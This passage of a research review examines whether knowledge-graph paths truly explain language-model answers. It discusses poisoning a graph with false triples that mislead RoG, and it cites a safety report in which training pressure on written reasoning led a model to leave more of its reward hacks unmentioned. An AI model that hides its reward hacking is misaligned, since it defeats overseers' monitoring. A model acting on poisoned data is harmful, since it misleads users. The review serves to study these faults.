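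This model was right 92.7% of the time. Two graph neural networks reached about 70%, and a classifier with 29 hand-made features reached 66.5%. Upadhyay and colleagues think BERT did better because it can match words in the claim with words in the triples. The results on negated claims fit this explanation, since BERT got 91.7% of those claims right and the graph networks only about half.

They did not report results for a BERT model fine-tuned on the claims alone, so the 92.7% does not show how much the triples contributed. Some of it may come from clues in the shape of the graph. The most useful hand-made feature was the number of disconnected pieces that the triples formed, which does not depend on what any triple means.

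The researchers also varied the triples in the training examples, using a smaller set of 9,645 claims. Every model then took the same test, with the original unselected triples:

| Triples in each training example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All of them, cut off at BERT's limit of 512 tokens | 52.7 |
| Ten at random | 73.5 |
| Ten chosen by fixed rules and by shared words | 77.5 |
| Ten chosen with help from GPT-4.1-mini | 78.9 |

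Relevant triples were better than random ones by only about five points. The random triples also concerned the entities in the claim, so they had some relevance. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the 52.7% score mainly to the cut-off, which removed part of the text in about half the examples. But the model that scored 92.7% had the same cut-off and about nine times as many examples, so the shortage of examples must also have mattered. Because only the training triples differed, the experiment shows which triples helped BERT learn, but not which ones a given answer depended on.

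For a comparison between memory and the graph, they turned to two larger models that they prompted without fine-tuning. On 300 claims, GPT-4o-mini was right 71.7% of the time from memory and 84.3% of the time with the triples. GPT-4.1-mini went from 74.7% to 84.0%. For GPT-4.1-mini they also counted how often the two conditions agreed, which Zha and colleagues did not do for BERTRL and KG-BERT:

| | Right with triples | Wrong with triples |
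|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 203 | 21 |
| Wrong from memory | 49 | 27 |

GPT-4.1-mini judged 252 claims correctly with the triples, but it had already judged 203 (81%) of them correctly without the triples. For those 203 claims, a correct answer is not evidence that the model used the triples. The model also made 21 new mistakes when it had the triples, which the average gain of 9.3 points doesn't show.

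The 49 improvements have several causes. The model had no stored knowledge about some obscure people, and the triples supplied it. In other cases the triples showed what the benchmark counts as true. For example, when the model judged from memory the claim that the artist Keith Haring had a predecessor, it took "predecessor" to mean an artistic influence, but FactKG means a formal relation in DBpedia, and Haring has none. The prompt with triples also added worked examples of reasoning and an instruction to use only the evidence, which may account for some of the gain.

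Every response with triples cited some of them, six on average out of about 37. Upadhyay and colleagues write at one point that this confirms the model engaged with the evidence, but in their limitations section they state that a citation alone does not establish that the answer depends on the cited triple. The table supports this more careful reading, since the model could cite triples for 203 answers it already had.

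### False facts in the graph

The strongest evidence that a fine-tuned model relies on its paths comes from security research on RoG, the system that plans a sequence of relations and then reads the matching paths. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, added a small number of false triples to the graph for each question. Some of these triples completed a path from the question to a wrong answer, while others were random. The table gives RoG's F1 in per cent:

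| Graph | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.3 | 54.9 |
| With random false triples | 67.4 | 49.8 |
| With false triples that lead to a wrong answer | 38.1 | 36.5 |

RoG can answer many WebQSP questions without any paths, so it had probably memorised the right answer to some of the questions it now got wrong. In those cases, the false path influenced its answer more than the memorised knowledge did. The wrong answers were the ones the false triples pointed to, which is better evidence of reliance on the paths than a fall in accuracy when paths are missing. On WebQSP, RoG's top answer was one of these wrong answers for 43% of the questions.

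However, the fall in F1 overstates how badly RoG was misled. RoG can return several answers to a question, and it often added a false answer without dropping the true one. The share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 85.9% to 75.6%, while precision, the share of returned answers that are correct, fell from 74.0% to 34.2%.

The random triples may have done little harm because RoG never retrieved them, since its search returns only paths that fit the plan. *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration* (2025) removes this possibility by putting 30 irrelevant or incorrect paths into the text that RoG's model reads. F1 on CWQ fell by only 2.2%. Together, the two studies suggest that the model does not repeat whatever it finds in its input, and gives more weight to paths whose relations suit the question. This partly supports premise 4, although GPT wrote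 the 30 extra paths and they may have been easy to dismiss.

Fine-tuning is probably not the main reason for RoG's sensitivity to false triples. Zhao and colleagues gave the paths that RoG retrieved to five general-purpose models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. With false triples, these models lost 36% to 44% of their original F1, and RoG's own model lost 46%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models better at using a graph are also more sensitive to false triples. This is right in absolute terms, since RoG's model lost the most F1, but it also started with the highest F1.

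The design of the whole system seems to matter more. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* uses a small fine-tuned model to propose paths and answers, and a general-purpose model to make the final choice. It lost only 10% of its F1 on WebQSP. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose model filters out some of the false answers. If it does so from memory, the system is more robust because it relies less on its paths, which therefore explain less of its answers.

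### Missing facts and familiar names

Removing true triples gives less favourable results. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) deleted the triple that directly answers each question, so a system had to infer the answer from other facts in the graph, which is close to link prediction. Most systems did poorly, though trained ones such as RoG held up better than the rest.

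Scores were also substantially higher when the entities had readable names, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the systems relied on memory. Readable names might also make a path easier to interpret, so memory may not account for the whole difference. *MissDiag* (2026) warns more generally that a lower score in tests with missing facts can reflect the lost evidence, the system's response to the loss, or how the researchers count correct answers, and that a single average cannot separate these causes.

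*PertReason* (2026) tests language models on how cells respond to interventions, with and without biological pathways in the prompt. The pathways generally improved both the accuracy of the answers and the quality of the reasoning. Even without pathways, a model fine-tuned for the task did better than the untuned models, so it must have stored some of what it needed in its weights. But without them it often gave the correct answer for the wrong reason.

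## Evidence from large language models that answer from graph facts or from memory

Large general-purpose models store far more facts than BERT, so they can more often answer correctly without being given a path. Most studies of whether such models answer from a graph or from memory use prompting without fine-tuning. Their results show how supplied and memorised facts compete, but they apply to a fine-tuned model such as BERTRL only by analogy.

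### Irrelevant facts and missing paths

The most detailed of these prompting studies, which Canedo published in September 2026, covers six models, 125 questions and 30,841 trials. Each question comes with a database query that finds its answer in Wikidata. Canedo used the query to identify the triples that lead to the answer (the answer path), then added true facts about nearby entities until the prompt held 50 triples. F1 here measures how well the words of the model's answer match the reference answer, from 0 to 1.

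One experiment on four of the models kept the answer path in the prompt and replaced the other triples with facts from an unrelated question. F1 was 0.579 with none of those triples replaced and 0.583 with all of them replaced. A model that already knows the answer can ignore the prompt, which could have hidden some harm from the replacement. But F1 also changed very little on the 48 questions that the models could not answer without a graph (by 0.015, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.066).

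The models could evidently find the relevant triples among irrelevant ones. Systems such as K-Paths present everything the model received as the rationale, but much of that text may have made no difference to the answer. However, the answer path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so even the worst prompt was nearly half relevant.

Another experiment removed the answer path by giving the model all of its triples from a different question. These are the average F1 scores for the six models under two instructions:

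| Facts in the prompt | Use only the supplied facts | Use your own knowledge too |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| From another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 (slightly different instruction) |

With no facts in the prompt, the stricter instruction cut F1 from 0.299 to 0.035, so the models mostly followed it and left out answers they could have given from memory.

### When the model needed the path

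When the model was given the wrong facts and allowed to use memory, its average F1 was 0.231. It scored 0.551 on questions it could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest, so about 41% of the cases must have been in the first group.

When a system prints the correct answer path next to a correct answer, the path may have had no effect on the answer. A model that could have answered without the facts might well have given the same answer next to an irrelevant path. If the model could not have answered without them, it needed something in the prompt, and the path is the obvious candidate. The reader sees the same display in both cases, so telling them apart requires one extra run in which the model gets the question without any facts.

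That extra run shows which answers the model could give from memory alone, although it may have used the path for those too. The score of 0.006 also needs some caution because the change removed the answer's name from the prompt along with the chain, as in the tests of RoG without paths.

The models also differed in how readily they fell back on memory. GPT-5 scored 0.387 with the wrong facts and 0.334 with none, so irrelevant triples did not stop it from recalling answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with the wrong facts, even though the instruction allowed it to use its own knowledge. A path printed beside one of Haiku's answers is therefore more likely to have mattered than the same path beside one of GPT-5's. (The instructions with and without facts were not identical, so the figures for single models are rough.)

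Telling a model to use only the supplied facts may not make the path the real reason for its answer. The score of 0.005 shows that the models almost never gave a remembered answer that the supplied facts did not contain, but memory could still help a model choose among the names that the facts do contain. This may be why RoG's model preferred Busch Stadium to Roger Dean Stadium, although the paths to the two were equally good. Canedo's experiment could not detect this kind of help, because it supplied triples from another question, which seldom include the right answer.

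Canedo tried to measure how much memory adds when the correct facts are present, by comparing the instruction that permitted the use of memory with the stricter one, but concluded that the experiment could not determine this. The stricter instruction also required a line beginning with "Answer:", while the other let the model reply freely, and the scoring program had trouble reading free replies. With a backup method for reading them, permission to use memory appeared to raise F1 by 0.045. Without the backup method, it appeared to lower F1 by 0.039 on the same replies. Both results were statistically significant.

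### The retracted finding

Canedo at first found that facts from the graph helped on short questions and hurt on long ones. The prompts with facts told the model to use only those facts, whereas the prompts without facts had no such restriction. The comparison therefore set a model that could not use its memory against one that could, and on long questions memory won. Canedo retracted the finding and repeated the comparison with the strict instruction on both sides. The table shows the change in F1 from adding the correct facts:

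| Steps in the question | Original comparison | Memory forbidden on both sides | Memory allowed on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Gain | +0.809 | +0.699 |
| Two | Gain | +0.521 | +0.234 |
| Three | −0.082 | +0.268 | +0.061 |
| Four | −0.338 | +0.147 | −0.120 |

The middle comparison is fair, but it measures how useful the facts are to a model that is not allowed to use anything else. The last column comes closer to measuring what a path adds to memory, and in that column the benefit had almost disappeared by three steps.

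The fall at four steps is weak evidence that facts can do harm, because it is based on only 12 questions and the supplied triples contained the answer to just four of them. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the program supplied facts about Alexander von Humboldt and Alex Salmond instead. The instructions in the last column also differed slightly, the same kind of flaw that led to the retraction. All the questions with three or more steps came from a different collection than the shorter ones, so any trend across the rows could also reflect differences between the collections.

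### Did the models follow the path?

A few of Canedo's smaller experiments bear on the fourth premise of the argument for paths, that the model uses a path the way a reader would expect. One compared seven ways of writing the triples. Five spelled out the relation names and scored between 0.580 and 0.589. The other two gave only Wikidata's codes, such as P166 for "award received", and scored 0.503 and 0.495. The models therefore seem to have used the meaning of the relations, although the two formats with codes also have a more cumbersome syntax, which could account for part of the gap.

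There is less evidence that the models followed the path one step at a time. Scattering its triples through the prompt instead of keeping them together changed F1 by only 0.006. Asking the models to follow the connections one step at a time slightly lowered their scores on questions of every length above one step. Canedo also split the longer questions into steps and supplied exactly the right triples for each step, together with the previous step's answer. F1 was 0.520, compared with 0.578 when the model saw all the triples at once, although the split version should be ideal for a model that reasons along the path. A model can depend on every fact in a path without combining the facts in the order they are printed.

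### Citing facts that were in the prompt

Canedo also reports an average evidence faithfulness of 0.85, which is the share of the triples cited by the model that match triples in the prompt. A model that recalls an answer and then looks for a supplied triple to cite still gets a perfect score, so the score measures only whether the cited triples come from the prompt.

Evidence faithfulness and answer accuracy often diverged. When the models had to cite their evidence before answering, evidence faithfulness rose by 0.028 and F1 fell by 0.021. Turtle, a standard notation for graphs, had the highest F1 of the seven formats and the lowest evidence faithfulness. Another format, Cypher, initially scored even lower on faithfulness because the scoring program did not recognise triples that the models had cited correctly in Cypher's own notation. Canedo noticed the error, and correcting it raised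 Cypher's score from 0.686 to 0.839.

Evidence faithfulness fell from 0.914 to 0.888 as irrelevant triples replaced the nearby ones. Canedo attributes this to the models citing irrelevant triples more often. But by the stated definition, an irrelevant triple still counts as faithful if it was in the prompt, so the fall should mean that the models cited more triples that were not in the prompt.

### Scoring the source of an answer

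*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, from August 2026, scores the source of the whole answer instead of its citations. Its system, CCoR, also prompts a model without fine-tuning it. For example, to find American directors who have worked with a winner of the Best Actor Oscar, the model chooses one chain of relations that leads from the award to its winners and on to the directors they have worked with, then a second chain that filters the directors by nationality. A database query runs both chains and returns the answer.

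If the second chain fails, the model filters the directors from memory. If the first chain fails, the model answers the whole question from memory. The knowledge-grounded rate, or KGR, turns the paper's three groups of answers into points, with 1 for the graph alone, 0.5 for the graph and memory together, and 0 for memory alone:

KGR = (answers from the graph + 0.5 × answers partly from the graph) / all answers

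If six answers come from the graph, two come partly from it and two come from memory, KGR is (6 + 1)/10, or 70%. A second measure, Faithful-F1, is KGR multiplied by the ordinary F1.

The paper compares CCoR with two earlier prompting systems. Think-on-Graph (ToG) explores the graph one entity at a time and keeps the three most promising entities at each step, so it would drop 94 of the 97 Best Actor winners. Plan-on-Graph (PoG) plans its route first and can go back to correct mistakes. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini, in per cent:

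| Method | WebQSP: F1 | WebQSP: KGR | WebQSP: Faithful-F1 | CWQ: F1 | CWQ: KGR | CWQ: Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without a graph | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ToG | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| PoG | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

The first row, where the model had no graph, matters most for judging explanations. The model still reached an F1 of 47.7 on WebQSP, about 61% of CCoR's score, so it must have memorised many of the answers that CCoR took from the graph.

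When CCoR takes an answer entirely from the graph, its explanation is good in one respect, because anyone can rerun the query that produced the answer and see which triples it used. BERTRL offers no explanation this exact, since the score it gives a path also depends on BERT's weights.

However, KGR records how the model reached an answer, not whether the answer would have changed without the graph facts, which is what reliance depends on. One of the paper's examples asks what team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. CCoR found eight teams, filtered them by fight song and returned the Washington Huskies football team, for 1 point. If the triple about the fight song were deleted, the second chain would fail, and the model would choose among the eight teams from memory. The points would drop to 0.5, but the model might well choose the Huskies again.

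Something similar seems to have happened on a larger scale when the researchers removed CCoR's second chain, so that the model always filtered candidates from memory. On CWQ, KGR fell from 69.1% to 49.8%, but F1 fell only from 57.8% to 52.0%. For many questions, the source of the final choice must have changed with little effect on the answer.

Faithful-F1 has a separate weakness, because it multiplies two averages. A system could take half of its answers from the graph and get them all wrong, and recall the other half and get them all right. Its F1 and KGR would both be 0.5, so its Faithful-F1 would be 0.25, although none of its correct answers came from the graph. Multiplying the two scores for each question before averaging would give 0.

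### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may naturally take this text as the explanation. In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (2024), Nguyen, Luo and colleagues checked such reasoning against the Freebase knowledge graph. They prompted six models, from Mistral 7B to ChatGPT, to answer questions that required two or more steps and to write each step in a fixed format. A program matched each step to the most similar triple in the graph, then checked whether the triples formed a connected path from the question to a correct answer.

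The models did better on answers than on reasoning. On CWQ, ChatGPT's F1 was 49.9 for answers and 37.1 for reasoning. Averaged over the six models, the gap was 15.8 points on CWQ and 16.4 on GrailQA, another set of Freebase questions. The models could still usually tell whether a reasoning path was valid, and ChatGPT was right about 90% of the time.

Some of the gap comes from the checking method. Two people reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's responses and found that the checking program had missed about 16% of the valid ones. Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that the gap grows with model size, but their figures for CWQ don't show this clearly. The gap was 12.7 points for ChatGPT and 13.1 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and it was largest for a mid-sized model.

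They call reasoning faithful if its path exists in the graph, so this too is a test of traceability. If the written steps do not lead to the answer, the model probably did not get the answer by following them. A valid path is weaker evidence that the model did follow it, since a model that has recalled the answer can also write a valid path to it.

### Training a model to label its sources

The remaining results concern fine-tuned models. In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write its reasoning and label the source of each step. One tag marks a step as coming from the knowledge graph, and another marks it as inferred by the model. Two more tags mark whether a step was effective, meaning that the answer needed it. The model also learned to write paths, such as one from the American League West, a baseball division, to the Seattle Mariners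 and then to their mascot, the Mariner Moose.

A larger Qwen model wrote the training examples from prompts containing the question, the correct answer and paths from the graph. It was therefore explaining an answer it had been given, as Gemini was in the demonstrations for Explore-on-Graph. The larger model also labelled which steps were effective. Nobody tested these labels by removing a step to see whether the answer changed, so the fine-tuned model learned to reproduce another model's untested labels.

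To check the source tags, Wu and colleagues took 300 test questions for which the model had used both. They removed the tags and asked GPT-6 Sol whether the supplied paths supported each claim:

| Tag on the claim | Supported by the supplied paths | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| From the graph | 1,414 (81.0%) | 331 |
| Inferred | 212 (26.0%) | 602 |

The model tagged 79% of the claims correctly, where the correct tag is "graph" for a supported claim and "inferred" for an unsupported one. Tagging every claim "graph" would have been correct 64% of the time. The tags are therefore informative, but a reader who trusted them would be misled on about one claim in five.

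This check compares the text with the prompt. A supplied path may contain a fact that the model has also memorised, and GPT-6 Sol could not determine whether the model had used the path or its memory. The tags can therefore correctly identify where a reader could look up a fact but misidentify where the model got it.

The tags also contributed little to the answers. When Wu and colleagues trained the model without them, its Hits@1 with paths from the graph rose from 87.1% to 88.1% on WebQSP and from 65.6% to 68.1% on CWQ. Training on the written reasoning did help, since Hits@1 was about three points lower on both datasets without it. This result does not show whether the model uses the reasoning it writes when it answers a new question.

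The closest the study comes to testing this is a comparison of the same model with different paths, or none:

| Paths available to the model | WebQSP: Hits@1 | WebQSP: F1 | CWQ: Hits@1 | CWQ: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 63.6 | 56.5 | 50.4 |
| Written by the model from memory | 76.8 | 61.8 | 59.4 | 52.6 |
| Retrieved from the graph | 87.1 | 74.1 | 65.6 | 57.4 |

Retrieved paths clearly helped. Paths that the model wrote from memory made almost no difference on WebQSP and helped a little on CWQ, where questions need more steps. So for most of its correct answers on WebQSP, the model could have shown a path that it wrote but did not need. On a set of medical questions it had not been trained on, the paths it wrote lowered its average rating from 0.80 to 0.74, which suggests that they can influence the answer and sometimes make it worse.

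The comparison has a flaw like the one that misled Canedo. Both prompts included a request for an answer, but only the prompt with paths also included a request for the reasoning, and some of the differences may come from that extra request.

Retrieval also failed for 33% of the CWQ questions, because none of the three relation sequences the model proposed matched a path in the graph. If the model answered any of these questions correctly, it did so without a retrieved path, but Wu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

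### Training on paths and answering without them

Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2026), in *Follow the Path*, used a graph only to prepare training data for a method they call fs1. They took questions from CWQ and found the shortest Wikidata paths between the entities in each question and the correct answer. They gave these paths to two large reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which generated reasoning and answers from them. They kept about 3,900 examples that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned eight smaller models on them. The fine-tuned models answer new questions without the graph, so all the facts in their reasoning come from their weights.

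The paths improved the training examples, raising the share of questions the large models answered correctly from 51% to 67%. Since the paths ended at the correct answer, the models must often have been given that answer and produced a different one, unless the search found no path for many of the questions.

The main result is a gain of 6 to 14 percentage points in pass@16 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Pass@16 counts a question as answered if at least one of 16 attempts is right. Zhang and colleagues describe this measure as an upper bound because a user would still have to find the right attempt.

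With a single attempt, the gains were much smaller. The table gives the accuracy of the same model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on reasoning written without paths, and after fine-tuning on reasoning written with them:

| Questions | Original model | Reasoning without paths | Reasoning with paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 0.428 | 0.471 | 0.477 |
| ExaQT | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.361 |
| GrailQA | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.344 |
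| Mintaka | 0.674 | 0.680 | 0.682 |
| SimpleQA | 0.087 | 0.094 | 0.078 |
| WebQSP | 0.621 | 0.563 | 0.576 |

The last two columns differ by no more than 0.016, and the differences nearly cancel out. The effect of model size was irregular. Reasoning with paths was better on all six question sets for the Qwen model with half a billion parameters, but worse on all six for the 3-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models depend less on guidance from paths because they store more knowledge.

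All of these figures are scores for the final answer. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the paths in the fine-tuned models' reasoning exist in Wikidata, and they acknowledge that their method does not guarantee correct intermediate steps. Their paper is good evidence that path-based examples can help a model, especially a small one, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the written path explains an answer.

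Neither study tested whether the written path drives the answer, and training that targets the text cannot show whether it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon about a small training run at Google. In that run, training pressure on a model's written reasoning cut its hacking-related terms by 61%, while the share of reward hacks (shortcuts to a high score) that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

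A direct test would stop the model after it has written its path, change one entity in the path and let the model finish. For example, the tester could replace the Seattle Mariners with another team from the same division. A model that relies on its written path should then name the new team's mascot, while one that had already chosen its answer would still write "Mariner Moose". Other researchers could run this test on both systems, because Wu and colleagues have published their code and Zhang and colleagues have published their models.
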